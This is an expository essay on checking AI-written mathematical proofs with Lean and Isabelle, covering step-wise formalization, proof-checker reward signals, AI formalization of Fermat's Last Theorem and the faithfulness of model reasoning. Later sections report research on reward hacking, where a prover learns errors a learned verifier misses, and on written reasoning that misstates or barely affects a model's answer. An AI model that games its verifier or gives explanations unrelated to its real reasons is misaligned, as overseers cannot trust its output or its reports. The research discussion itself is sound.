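Each theorem is correct (`omega` is a tactic for simple integer arithmetic). The conclusion of `step3` is absurd because it means that *b* − *a*, a whole number, equals 1/2. We could reach it only by applying `step1` and `step2` to the same *n*, which is impossible because `step1` assumes that *n* is even and `step2` assumes that it is odd.

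In a single Lean proof, the context after "let n be a whole number" says only that *n* is a whole number. Before using *n* = 2*k*, the writer would have to prove that such a *k* exists, which is impossible because *n* might be odd. A system that only counted passed steps would give the argument a perfect score.

### Joining the steps

*StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by building one proof sentence by sentence. The system translates each sentence into Isabelle and checks it together with the sentences that have already passed, which can serve as premises. At the end, Isabelle checks that the steps together prove the goal. If the system can't prove a step that the user believes, the user can put it on hold and continue, which leaves a gap like Lean's `sorry`.

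Hu and colleagues tested StepProof on grade-school word problems with a small model, Llama 3 8B. When the model translated each solution step by step, it produced complete proofs for 6.1% of the solutions at the first attempt, compared with 5.3% when it translated each solution all at once. With up to ten retries for each failed step, it completed 27.9%.

In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) chose a domain where translation is much easier. Their method, PRoSFI, trains a model on logic puzzles whose premises come with formal versions. In one puzzle, Hattie has moral courage, everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles, and Hattie gains community respect if she stands up for hers. The question is whether she gains it.

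The model first reasons in prose, then writes a summary in a fixed format. Each entry contains a formal conclusion and a list of the premises or earlier entries it depends on. A program turns every entry into a small problem for a prover. The model gets the full reward of 1 only if its answer is right and every entry passes. If the answer is right but any entry fails, it gets 0.3.

As long as each entry cites only premises and earlier entries, a summary that passes is a formal derivation of the answer. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the summary may leave out some of the prose reasoning, so they had another language model judge the prose itself. On hard puzzles, a model trained only on final answers gave the right answer 91.3% of the time, but the judge found both the answer and the reasoning correct in only 22.0% of cases. With PRoSFI, the figures were 93.0% and 76.1%. The judge's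 strictness may explain part of the remaining gap of 17 percentage points. When Chen and colleagues checked ten PRoSFI outputs by hand, the judge had rejected two over minor slips, such as the wrong name for a rule.

*ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2026) translates proofs in undergraduate mathematics using a dependency graph like the one in Pseudo-Formalization. A model divides a proof into steps and records which earlier steps each one uses. A program then checks the graph for circular dependencies and for steps that don't lead to the conclusion. Other models turn each step into a Lean lemma and prove it using only the premises the graph allows.

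For example, one proof shows that if *x*⁵ + 7*x*³ + 5*x* ≥ *x*⁴ + *x*² + 8, then *x* ≥ 0. The proof assumes that *x* is negative. Every term on the left is then negative, so the left side is negative. Every term on the right is positive, so the right side is positive. The inequality therefore fails. In ProofFlow, each of these claims is a lemma, and the final lemma can use only the claims about the two sides.

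The table compares these systems with the five conditions.

| Condition | Safe | StepProof | PRoSFI | ProofFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful theorem | No formal theorem for the whole problem | Not tested | Formal version comes with the puzzle | A model scores the translation |
| Faithful steps | A model judged 81% faithful | Not tested | No check of the summary against the prose | A model scores each translation |
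| Shared context | No | Yes | Yes | Each lemma lists its own premises |
| Every step checked | No, a model can exempt steps | Yes, unless a user puts one on hold | Only steps in the summary | Yes, if the graph includes them all |
| Checked link to the conclusion | No | Yes | Yes | The last lemma states the theorem, but the lemmas remain separate |

Each ProofFlow lemma takes the earlier conclusions it needs as hypotheses, and the pipeline produces a graph of lemmas that Lean has checked separately. To prove the theorem, someone would still have to apply each lemma to the ones before it. Lean would report an error if a hypothesis didn't match the conclusion meant to supply it.

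Cabral and colleagues tested ProofFlow on 184 theorems, scoring it on a scale from 0 to 1. A step counts toward the score only if its Lean code compiles, it depends on the right earlier steps and its translation is faithful. ProofFlow scored 0.545, and a variant in which every step could use all earlier ones scored 0.417. Translating the whole proof at once scored 0.279. The researchers' own Lean adaptation of StepProof's method scored at most 0.046, largely because one error spoils all the steps after it.

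The scoring favours ProofFlow to some extent. It assumes that ProofFlow's lemmas depend on the right steps, while a whole-proof translation gets no marks if it contains a single error. Whole-proof translation did better on a simpler measure, producing code that compiled from beginning to end for 57.1% of the theorems, compared with 37.5% for ProofFlow. Following the text makes it harder to finish a proof because the translator can't go around a difficult step.

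### What a failed step shows

A prose step may be right even when its formal version fails. Liu and colleagues explain that the translation may be wrong or the prover may run out of attempts. One failure is weak evidence against a solution, since in their data 40.4% of the steps whose proof failed came from solutions with the correct answer, compared with 56.7% of the steps that passed.

Some sentences fail because they make no provable claim. A solution to one of StepProof's number theory problems includes the remark "Make sure you see why this is the case." It also multiplies both sides of a congruence by 7 and only afterwards explains why this is reversible. A human reader can follow both, but Hu and colleagues had to delete the remark and move the explanation earlier. In a sample of 100 problems, such edits raised the share of complete proofs from 6% to 12%.

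ProofFlow includes a procedure for finding the cause of a failure. It first scores how faithful the translation is. If the score is high enough but the prover can't prove the lemma, it tries to prove the negation. A proof of the negation means that the lemma, as translated, is false, and the system then attributes the error to the original text.

In ProofFlow's best configuration, 53.3% of 1,737 steps went through without a problem. The system attributed a failure to the translation in 38.9% of the steps, to the prover in 5.6% and to the prose proof in 2.2%. So it attributed fewer than one failure in twenty to the prose proof.

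Some of those failures exposed real mistakes. One proof in the benchmark stated that

3*a*³ − 3*a*²*b* − 3*ab*² + 3*b*³ = (*a*² − *b*²)(*a* − *b*),

but the left side is three times the right. Another proved an inequality about two vectors, *X* and *Y*, from the properties of a quadratic polynomial. It overlooked the case *Y* = 0, where the polynomial is no longer quadratic.

Even a proof of the negation does not always mean that the author made a mistake. The system also flagged a line where "we get" introduces the equation (*r*√3/2)² + (*r*/2 − 1)² = 1. For positive *r*, this is true only when *r* = 1. Cabral and colleagues classify the line as ambiguous, because "we get" suggests that the equation holds for every *r*, when it is a condition on *r*. A reader following the calculation could well understand it correctly.

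### What a successful proof shows

A successful formal proof doesn't show that the prose argument was right, because the prover looks for any proof of the conclusion and may not use the reason given in the text. Suppose an author writes, "Since 7 is odd, 7 is prime." This is bad reasoning, because 9 is odd but not prime. But the formal statement "if 7 is odd, then 7 is prime" is true, and Lean can prove it by calculation without using the premise.

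Cabral and colleagues found provers taking such detours around correct text. One proof that the square of an odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8 starts with *n* = 2*k* + 1, expands *n*² to 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1 and factors this as 4*k*(*k* + 1) + 1. When the prover had access to all the earlier steps, it proved the factored form from *n* = 2*k* + 1 without using the expansion. In another example, about an arithmetic sequence, the prover reached the conclusion without using four of the five intermediate steps.

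These detours did no harm because the steps the prover ignored were correct and had their own proofs. The risk is greater when a system translates a whole proof at once, because a wrong step may disappear. Suppose an author uses the faulty factorization above to show that 3*a*³ − 3*a*²*b* − 3*ab*² + 3*b*³ is never negative when *a* and *b* are positive. The conclusion is true, because the product (*a*² − *b*²)(*a* − *b*) equals (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*)², which is never negative, and multiplying by the missing 3 doesn't change that. A translator could insert the 3, or let a tactic prove the inequality another way, and the kernel would accept the result. After such a silent repair, the formal proof is correct, but Lean's output doesn't show that the printed proof contains a false equation.

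Chen and colleagues asked their small model to write Lean proofs directly after its prose reasoning. Few of the proofs compiled, and those that did typically consisted of one call to a general-purpose tactic and had little connection to the reasoning they were supposed to support.

ProofFlow reduces the problem by withholding premises the text doesn't use. The prover can still ignore a premise it has, as in the example about 7. A program could catch this by comparing the premises each formal proof uses with those the text cites. This would also flag some harmless shortcuts, so a person would have to look at each flagged case.

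### Translating whole proofs

The largest formalizations of the past year did not try to follow a text sentence by sentence. The AI system reads a paper or textbook, works out its own definitions and lemmas, and produces a formal proof of the main result. Hales lists these milestones:

| Date | What AI formalized | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | The prime number theorem (Math, Inc.) | People helped when the AI got stuck |
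| January 2026 | Large parts of a topology textbook (Josef Urban) | 130,000 lines in two weeks |
| March 2026 | The densest sphere packing in 24 dimensions (Math, Inc.) | About 500,000 lines, later reduced to 200,000 |
| May 2026 | Large parts of 26 mathematics textbooks (Meta) | |
| September 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | 13 million lines in 11 days |
| September 2026 | A result on the equations of fluid flow (OpenAI) | Published together with the result itself |

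For comparison, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which people wrote by hand, has roughly 500,000 lines.

The Fermat project ran from 7 to 17 August 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude agents wrote statements, reviewed one another's statements and proved them. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and no other mathematics, though they sometimes commented on priorities. According to Anthropic's announcement, dozens of agents using an internal model comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 produced about six billion tokens of output.

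The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform for large formalization projects. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University research group whose members helped build the platform, describes it as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. The tree records which theorems depend on which, so many agents can work on different branches at once.

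Prove2Me checks each proof separately and takes the statements it cites as given. This makes the work manageable, but it leaves the same gap as in ProofFlow, because proofs that pass separately may not form one proof. When the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, one of the agents warned that it should still be described as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

The team then recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform as a single Lean project. The build fails if the final theorem depends on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. It also derives Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the version the agents proved. Comparator and nanoda also accepted the result. These checks gave the formal proof a shared context and a checked link to the conclusion.

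Informal review still played a large part. Agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, to avoid wasting work on false ones. These reviews caught several false statements but missed others. On the last day, a reviewing agent approved a lemma after arguing that two maps must be equal because they become equal when multiplied by a number *r*. Such cancellation can fail. On a 12-hour clock, for example, doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2. Another agent objected, and the reviewer found its mistake about an hour and a half before the project finished. The final theorem was never at risk, because the kernel would not have accepted a proof of the false lemma.

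The result certifies Fermat's Last Theorem but not any particular account of its proof. The agents followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of Andrew Wiles's argument, and proved the famous theorems it relies on, such as those of Mazur and Ribet, only in the special cases they needed. The project's documentation says not to cite these versions as formalizations of the general theorems.

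The agents were not always sure which argument they had followed. After completing the part of the proof based on Mazur's work, Claude had to reread the formal statements to find out. It had followed a 1977 paper, though it had the impression that people usually cite a different argument from 1978. An outside reader would find it even harder to match the code to a prose argument, because the published code has no comments and many of its names are machine-generated. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word.

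Checking such a proof also takes a large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code, his machine ran out of memory, and he made no claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores. Buzzard has a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that the result teaches nothing about mathematics but a great deal about what formalization can now do. Mathematicians had accepted the theorem for three decades, so the new development was the speed with which an AI system could formalize a proof of this size.

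Smaller projects are already much cheaper. Anthropic researchers took three days, using three personal subscriptions, to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

Mathematicians can keep a formalization closer to their own text by formalizing its main intermediate results as well as its conclusion. Taylor says that a paper of over 100 pages on differential equations typically divides into five or six largely independent parts. He and his colleagues formally verify some of these parts as checkpoints, which lets them take bigger risks elsewhere. If the formal statement is faithful, a checkpoint confirms that an intermediate claim is true, even if the formal proof takes a different route from the paper's. They can then still rely on that claim if another part of the paper fails.

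## What is guaranteed when a proof checker supplies the step labels?

A proof checker's labels guarantee only the formal steps that the checker examined. When a model writes its proofs in Lean, the kernel can check every finished proof, so the guarantee covers the model's output. If a model is trained on a checker's labels to grade prose, its grades are predictions and can be wrong.

Developers want labels from proof checkers because other labels take a lot of resources to produce or are unreliable. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that 30% of the annotated solutions for ProcessBench, a benchmark of step-by-step solutions, were discarded because the annotators disagreed too much. A common automatic method has a model continue a solution several times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer.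 This takes many model calls, and a wrong step can still get a good label if the model recovers from it.

### Rewarding single tactics

Lean's pass-or-fail result for a whole proof is an outcome signal, because it doesn't depend on how far a failed attempt got. Lean also reports which tactics ran without an error, which is a process signal. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) trained models on both signals together.

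Their models wrote four proofs of each theorem, and Lean had 15 seconds to check each one. An accepted proof earned an outcome reward of 1 and a rejected proof earned 0. Each tactic also got a score of its own:

- 1 if Lean accepted the whole proof
- −0.05 if Lean rejected the proof but the tactic came before the first error
- −0.1 if the tactic contained the first error or came after it

A tactic after the first error gets the lowest score even if nothing is wrong with it, because the model wrote it on top of an invalid step.

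Training lowers each tactic's score by the fraction of the four proofs that Lean accepted. If Lean accepted one of the four, each tactic in that proof scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. In the other three proofs, a tactic before the first error scores −0.30 and a later one scores −0.35. The fraction is higher for easy theorems, so training penalizes failed proofs of those theorems more heavily.

The tactic scores make the clearest difference when Lean rejects all four proofs. The outcome rewards are then all 0, so they don't favor any attempt over another. The tactic scores still separate the steps before the first error from those after it.

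The table gives results for one of the two models, STP-Lean. A problem counts as solved if Lean accepts any of 64 attempts.

| Further training | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Outcome rewards only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactic rewards only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% |

For one model, adding tactic rewards to outcome rewards raised the miniF2F score by 1.3 percentage points, or about three of the 244 problems. Its ProofNet score did not improve at 64 attempts, though at 32 attempts it rose from 17.4% to 18.6%. The other model gained 0.4 points on miniF2F and 0.9 on ProofNet. These are small improvements on small models, but they took almost no extra work because Lean was already checking every proof. When Kim and Yun used tactic rewards alone, the rewards helped little or even did harm.

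One reason is that a tactic can be valid and useless. Kim and Yun give an example from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, about functions *f* from the integers to the integers that satisfy

*f*(2*a*) + 2*f*(*b*) = *f*(*f*(*a* + *b*)) for all *a* and *b*.

The task is to prove that either *f* is 0 everywhere or *f*(*z*) = 2*z* + *c* for some constant *c*. The model substituted nine pairs of small numbers for *a* and *b*, starting with (0, 0) and (0, 1). It then called `omega`, the tactic for simple integer arithmetic, but the call failed.

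All nine substitutions are valid, but nine equations about particular numbers can't determine *f* at every integer. Leaving *b* general would have been more useful. Setting *a* = 1 gives *f*(2) + 2*f*(*b*) = *f*(*f*(*b* + 1)). Setting *a* = 0 and replacing *b* with *b* + 1 gives *f*(0) + 2*f*(*b* + 1) = *f*(*f*(*b* + 1)). The right-hand sides are equal, so *f*(*b* + 1) − *f*(*b*) is the same for every *b*, which is most of the solution. Lean would label these two substitutions valid, the same label it would give the nine useless ones.

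Tactic rewards therefore affect how often a model finds a proof, but not whether an accepted proof is valid. If Kim and Yun had scored the tactics at random, their models would probably have proved fewer theorems. The kernel would still have rejected invalid proofs, except any that exploited the bugs and loopholes described earlier.

### Labelling prose with Lean

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues wanted to train a verifier for prose proofs without paying people to label steps. In their method, LeanPRM, a model receives a theorem and writes a proof in numbered steps, each pairing a passage of ordinary mathematics with the Lean code for it. The model writes the whole proof without seeing Lean's response, because otherwise it would repair the mistakes that the researchers wanted to collect. The model isn't asked to make mistakes, but many of the theorems were hard enough that Claude Sonnet 5,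 which wrote most of the proofs, often failed.

Lean then checks the code in order. Every step before the first failure gets the label "correct", and the failing step and all later ones get the label "incorrect".

One theorem in the collection says that for every *k* ≥ 2 and every *N*, some number *n* greater than *N* divides the sum of the *k*th powers of its own divisors. The model's attempt went like this, with the prose shortened:

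| Prose | Lean | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Fix an arbitrary *N*. | `intro N` | Correct |
| Try *n* = 1. | `use 1` | Correct |
| Two things remain to be shown. | `constructor` | Correct |
| First, 1 is greater than *N*. | `exact absurd rfl (by decide)` | Incorrect |
| Second, 1 divides the sum, which is 1. | `simp [Nat.divisors_one]` | Incorrect |

The last step is true, but it gets the label "incorrect" because it follows a failure. The mistaken idea is in the second step, which passes because Lean accepts any whole number there, just as it accepted `use r` in the proof about even numbers. The labels therefore show where the proof first fails, which may be later than where its author went wrong.

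A Lean step can also fail when the mathematics is right. In a proof that 2ᵈ − 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1 whenever *d* divides *n*, the model correctly used the fact that *x* − *y* divides *xᵐ* − *yᵐ*, but cited the library's version of this fact in a form that Lean didn't accept.

A second model reads the proof and Lean's error message to separate such failures from mathematical errors. If it finds only a syntax error, it gets one chance to repair the code without changing the mathematics. Otherwise it assigns the failure to one of ten classes. Six are mathematical, such as an unjustified assumption or a missing case. The other four concern the formalization, such as applying a library theorem whose formal hypotheses don't hold. If Lean accepts the proof, the second model checks that the prose matches the code.

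The researchers dropped every proof whose first failure belonged to one of the four formalization classes. They also excluded prose that mentioned Lean or its tactics, and flawed proofs whose failing step contained a phrase that revealed the error, such as "does not follow". The final collection contains 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps; 6,370 of the proofs are labelled correct throughout and 4,264 contain an error.

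### How accurate are the labels?

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues audited the labels with Claude Opus 5, which checked the proofs without seeing the labels. In the first audit, before they removed the formalization failures, it disputed one of 52 proofs labelled correct. Of 47 labelled incorrect, it found an error in 27 and none in the other 20.

The second audit looked at the first failing step in 30 proofs from each of several classes. In the formalization classes, the auditor judged between 23 and 28 of the 30 steps to be sound, so the researchers removed those classes. They kept the mathematical classes, but the auditor disagreed with many labels there too, judging 13 of 30 steps sound in each of two classes, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds. The researchers explain that most of these steps are correct, but their Lean code failed for formal reasons and the second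 model misclassified them.

Those two classes make up about half of the mathematical failures. If 13 in 30 is typical of them, more than a fifth of the supposedly flawed proofs in the final collection have a sound step marked as their first error, even if the other four classes contain no such mistakes. The estimate is rough because the samples are small and the auditor was a single model from the same company as the models that wrote the proofs.

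The "correct" labels are much more reliable because they rest on an accepted formal proof, although a model still has to judge whether the prose matches it. Even so, one of the supposedly correct training proofs contained `sorry`. The "incorrect" labels rest on a failure to compile, which can have many causes. *LeanSide* (2026) reports similar trouble with a system that uses Lean to check people's prose proofs. Of 56 proofs that experts judged fully correct, the system marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete.

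*FaithSieve* (2026) treats a Lean result as strong evidence about a prose step only if the formal statement covers the same inference and expresses it faithfully. LeanPRM pairs prose with code, which helps with the first condition, but it relies on a model's judgement for the second.

### What the trained verifier learned

The verifier is Qwen3-4B, a small open model that never receives Lean input. It reads a theorem and the numbered prose steps, reasons about them, labels each step and gives an overall verdict.

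During training, 30% of the verifier's reward depends on the verdict and 70% on the step labels. For a flawed proof, the step part is the share of correct steps it labels correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it labels incorrect. If steps 5 and 6 of a proof are wrong and the verifier flags only step 6, these shares are 1 and 1/2, and the total reward is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. Because the shares are multiplied, a verifier that gives every step the same label usually scores zero on the step part.

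The researchers trained a second copy of the same model in the same way on PRM800K, OpenAI's collection of human labels. The table compares both trained copies with the untrained model.

| Benchmark and measure | Untrained | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench: proofs with every step label right | 48.2% | 60.3% | 74.7% |
| Hard2Verify: balanced accuracy on whole solutions | 37.1% | 63.1% | 72.8% |
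| IMO-GradingBench: balanced accuracy on whole solutions | 53.8% | 57.0% | 66.4% |
| PRMBench: first error located | 42.5% | 43.3% | 47.4% |
| ProcessBench: combined score on flawed and correct solutions | 74.3% | 83.0% | 74.9% |

LeanPRM-Bench is the least informative comparison between the verifiers trained on LeanPRM and PRM800K, although the LeanPRM verifier has its largest lead there. The same procedure produced the LeanPRM training data and the benchmark's 200 labelled proofs, so a verifier can score well partly by learning which sound steps Lean tends to reject. The results on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are better evidence because people graded those solutions, and they show that labels from Lean can improve a model's judgement of proofs written in prose.

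Training on PRM800K worked much better on ProcessBench, where the short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of the gap comes from a difference in standards. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, whereas Lean stops at any step it can't justify. In a longer training run, their verifier did raise more and more objections before the step that ProcessBench marks as the first error. They haven't examined whether those objections were reasonable, so the explanation remains untested.

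Training a third copy of the model only on getting final answers right raised its success rate on such problems from 30.0% to 47.5%, but barely changed its ability to check them. It scored 48.3% on LeanPRM-Bench, almost the same as the untrained model.

The researchers also tested whether the verifier could pick a correct proof from several. For each of 30 Olympiad-level problems, they drew 16 human-graded proofs and had the verifier choose one it accepted. The chosen proof was correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice and 33.2% for the verifier trained on PRM800K. The gain over chance is about one problem in 30, and almost two-thirds of the chosen proofs were wrong. The verifier trained on PRM800K hardly beat chance because it accepted 79% of all the proofs, although only about 30% were correct.

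### Training on formal steps alone

Kamoi and colleagues avoided the problem of matching prose to code by leaving prose out of the training data. Their method, FoVer, trains a verifier on solutions written in formal notation and then applies it to ordinary language. The training set has 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong. Logic puzzles, checked by the automatic solver Z3, supply half the steps, and Isabelle proofs of grade-school word problems supply the other half.

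Z3 checks a step by testing whether its premises and the negation of its conclusion can all be true together. For the step from "*A*" and "if *A* then *B*" to "*B*", they can't, so the step is valid. A step from "*B*" and "if *A* then *B*" to "*C*" is invalid because they can, for example when *A* and *B* are true and *C* is false.

Isabelle normally stops at the first error. To get a label for every step, Kamoi and colleagues ran it once per step with `sorry` in place of all the other justifications. Each label therefore indicates whether that step follows if the others are right.

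They point out that such checks can miss an error when a solution makes an assumption. Suppose the premises are *B*, "if *B* then *C*" and "if *C* then *A*", and the task is to prove *A*:

> From *B* and "if *B* then *C*", we get *C*. Assume *A*. Then *A* holds, as required.

An argument can pass every step check even though it assumes what it set out to prove. A check of the whole proof would reject it, because the assumption is still open at the end. Kamoi and colleagues left problems that involve assumptions out of their logic data. They suggest including such problems by combining the step checks with a check of the whole solution.

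Training verifiers on formal steps helped them judge steps written in prose. On ProcessBench, the share of comparisons in which a verifier scored a correct step above a wrong one rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for a verifier based on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 75.9% to 85.8% for one based on Qwen 2.5 7B. When the verifiers chose the best of seven solutions to mathematics problems, the share of right answers rose by less than two percentage points.

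The Llama verifier also became too strict in some cases. One problem asks for an integer *x* with 3/5 < *x*/7 < 7/9. The solution correctly derives that *x* lies between 4.2 and 245/45, but writes 245/45 as 5.44. After training, the verifier's score for this step fell from 1.00 to 0.68 because the exact value is 5.444... The rounding is harmless, since *x* must be 5 either way.

### Predicting the checker's verdict

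The three methods differ in what the checker examines and in who has the last word:

| Method | Text that gets labels | Source of the labels | Final judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Yun | Lean tactics | Lean | Lean's kernel |
| FoVer | Formal steps | Z3 and Isabelle | A trained verifier |
| LeanPRM | Prose steps | Lean, with failures sorted by a model | A trained verifier |

A soundness theorem applies to a system's rules. It doesn't extend to a model that has learned from examples of those rules being applied. Such a model can still misjudge a new proof, however many examples it has learned from.

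The proof of an inequality in LeanPRM-Bench illustrates the difference. It uses an algebraic identity that can supposedly be checked by expanding both sides, but one coefficient is wrong. Lean's `ring` tactic does the expansion and fails. A version of the LeanPRM verifier trained for longer accepted the whole proof. The verifier trained on PRM800K and all four commercial models in the earlier comparison detected the error.

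Better labels and larger models may make such mistakes rarer, though going from 4 to 8 billion parameters raised the LeanPRM-Bench score only from 74.7% to 75.0%. As long as the verifier misses some errors, the risk grows with the length of the proof, as in the earlier arithmetic.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest using their verifiers as reward models to train systems that write proofs. This brings back the risk that such a system learns to make errors the verifier misses. The risk is much lower for Kim and Yun's models because Lean checks every proof during training, and anyone can rerun Lean's kernel on the finished proof.

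### Does a certificate reveal the model's reasons?

A certificate, meaning a formal proof that the kernel has accepted, does not show how the model found the proof. The kernel checks only the proof term, so it would accept the same proof if the model had copied it or found it by luck on its sixty-fourth attempt.

Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true doesn't need the proof to show how it was found. Mathematicians, too, publish polished proofs that leave out how they found them. But people also read a model's written reasoning to learn why it gave its answer, and then the text has to reflect what led the model to that answer.

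Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, tried to tie explanations to a checker's verdicts. They trained small models so that a simple classifier could predict the verdict from a model's internal states while the model processed an explanation. One test used short Lean proofs, each paired with a sentence explaining why the proof works or fails. The classifier predicted Lean's verdict correctly every time after this training, and about half the time without it.

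They then swapped the explanations, so that a valid proof came with a sentence describing a failure, or the reverse. The classifier that read the explanation followed it in every case. It had learned to extract information about the sentence, whether or not the sentence was true of the proof.

In another test, the models had to describe computer programs. The classifier recovered checked facts about a program, such as how its running time grows, with 98.6% accuracy, but the written explanations often described other programs. For a program that sorts a list by repeatedly selecting the smallest remaining item, the model correctly labelled the running time as proportional to the square of the list's length, but its explanation described a program that adds up a list in a single pass. In the examples the researchers reviewed, the explanations gave the right running time about 18% of the time,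 while random guessing among the three options would be right 33% of the time.

The explanations were bad partly because the training data deliberately paired programs with explanations of other programs. The models were also tiny by current standards. Ananthula and Kumarappan use "unfaithful" to mean only that the explanations describe the wrong program, and they don't claim to have found what caused the answers. Their experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a model's internal states can encode a checker's verdict while its prose is about something else. Giving the extra training signal 10,000 times as much weight didn't improve the prose, because that signal acts on the internal states, not on the words the model produces.

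### Which written steps affect the answer?

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step of a model's reasoning changes its answer. They stopped the model before a step, had it finish the solution 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They repeated this from just after the step. The difference between the two rates is the step's influence.

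In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote two similar remarks questioning whether it had made a mistake. The first made no difference, but the second led it to find a sign error and raised the rate from about 52% to 94%.

Such steps were rare. In one set of solutions by a small model, 1.8% of the steps clearly changed the rate by more than 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues then trained other models to pick out the influential steps from the text alone. Of the steps these models were most confident about, 55–60% were influential in solutions with a wrong answer, compared with 8–16% in solutions with a right answer, where about 72% was achievable given the noise in the measurements.

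A step with no measured influence on the model can still be necessary to the argument. If a model would work out part of a calculation correctly every time, writing that part down doesn't change its chance of reaching the answer, but the proof still needs it. A step verifier or a kernel checks a step's place in the argument, whereas Du and colleagues measured its effect on the model, which is hard to see in the text.

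They also found that a model's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, helped mainly by increasing the share of responses that were likely to succeed from the first step. This share rose from 24% to 61%. They infer that such problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". That seems too strong, because each of the 50 continuations also contains reasoning. A high success rate at the start could mean that the model reasons reliably about those problems.

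A test with hints gives better evidence that written reasoning can have little effect on a model's answer. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 moral dilemmas and suggested an answer in the prompt. The model gave that answer 95% of the time, compared with 37% without the hint. The share of responses with at least one influential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it. In most of the hinted cases, the model was already heading for the suggested answer, and its written steps made little difference.

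Du and colleagues measured the reasoning of models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the numbers may differ for current systems. A model proving a hard theorem probably depends more on its written steps than one repeating a suggested answer. But a formal proof can't show whether the model relied on its written steps, because a model that got the answer from a hint can write a valid proof of it afterwards.

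### What a certificate is good for

People use process supervision for several purposes, and a proof checker serves some of them much better than others.

| Purpose | What a proof checker provides |
|---|---|
| Correct results | A guarantee, if the statement is faithful and the trusted base is right |
| Locating errors | The first formal step that fails, which may come after the real mistake or be only a coding problem |
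| Finding useful steps | Whether a step is valid, but not whether it leads anywhere |
| Knowing the model's reasons | Nothing |

To learn about a model's reasons, researchers have to experiment on the model. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factor described as decisive in the written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as that reasoning implies. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews other tests, in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short, insert mistakes into it or paraphrase it. The results depend on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a good result in one setting doesn't certify the explanation a model gives in another.

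## Can the guarantee reach arguments outside mathematics?

The guarantee extends only partly to arguments outside mathematics. A proof checker can certify that a conclusion about tax, medicine or machinery follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true. In mathematics, the premises are usually axioms, definitions or theorems with proofs of their own. Elsewhere, people have to support the premises with evidence and judge whether the formal vocabulary fits the case.

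### A benefits claim that passes

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCoT*, give a small legal example. A rule grants benefits to any child who is under 21 and resides with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. Does he qualify in 2023? In Lean, the argument that he does could look like this:

```lean
theorem charlie_qualifies {Person : Type} (charlie bob : Person)
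    (birthYear : Person → ℤ) (age : Person → ℤ → ℤ)
    (LivesWith Parent : Person → Person → Prop)
    (Qualifies : Person → Prop)
    (born : birthYear charlie = 2005)
    (home : LivesWith charlie bob)
    (parent : Parent bob charlie)
    (ageRule : ∀ x y, age x y ≤ y - birthYear x)
    (benefitRule : ∀ x, age x 2023 < 21 →
      (∃ p, LivesWith x p ∧ Parent p x) → Qualifies x) :
    Qualifies charlie := by
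  apply benefitRule
  · have h := ageRule charlie 2023
    omega
  · exact ⟨bob, home, parent⟩
```

The theorem has five premises: three facts about Charlie, a general rule about ages, and the benefit rule. The proof uses Charlie's birth year to derive that he is at most 18 in 2023, then names Bob as the parent he lives with, and every step is valid.

The proof doesn't depend on what `LivesWith` means. Someone could replace it with `PlaysChessWith` throughout, and the kernel would accept the same proof. The theorem holds for any relation that makes the premises true, so whoever applies it has to decide whether Charlie's actual living arrangement counts as living with someone.

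Suppose Charlie spends 30 weeks of the year in a student room in another city and the rest at Bob's house. His friends might say that he lives with Bob, but the rule says "reside with", and the formal version uses one predicate for both phrases. An official who counts nights would find that Charlie spends only about 155 of 365 with Bob, and might refuse the claim. Another might treat term time as a temporary absence and grant it. Adding a definition of residence to the Lean code would settle the matter formally, but the legal dispute is about which definition to choose.

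The benefit rule could also be false as written, for example if another section of the law excludes married children. The proof from the short rule would still be valid, because a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added. But in legal argument a new fact or provision can overturn a conclusion that seemed secure, so the formal rule has to include its exceptions.

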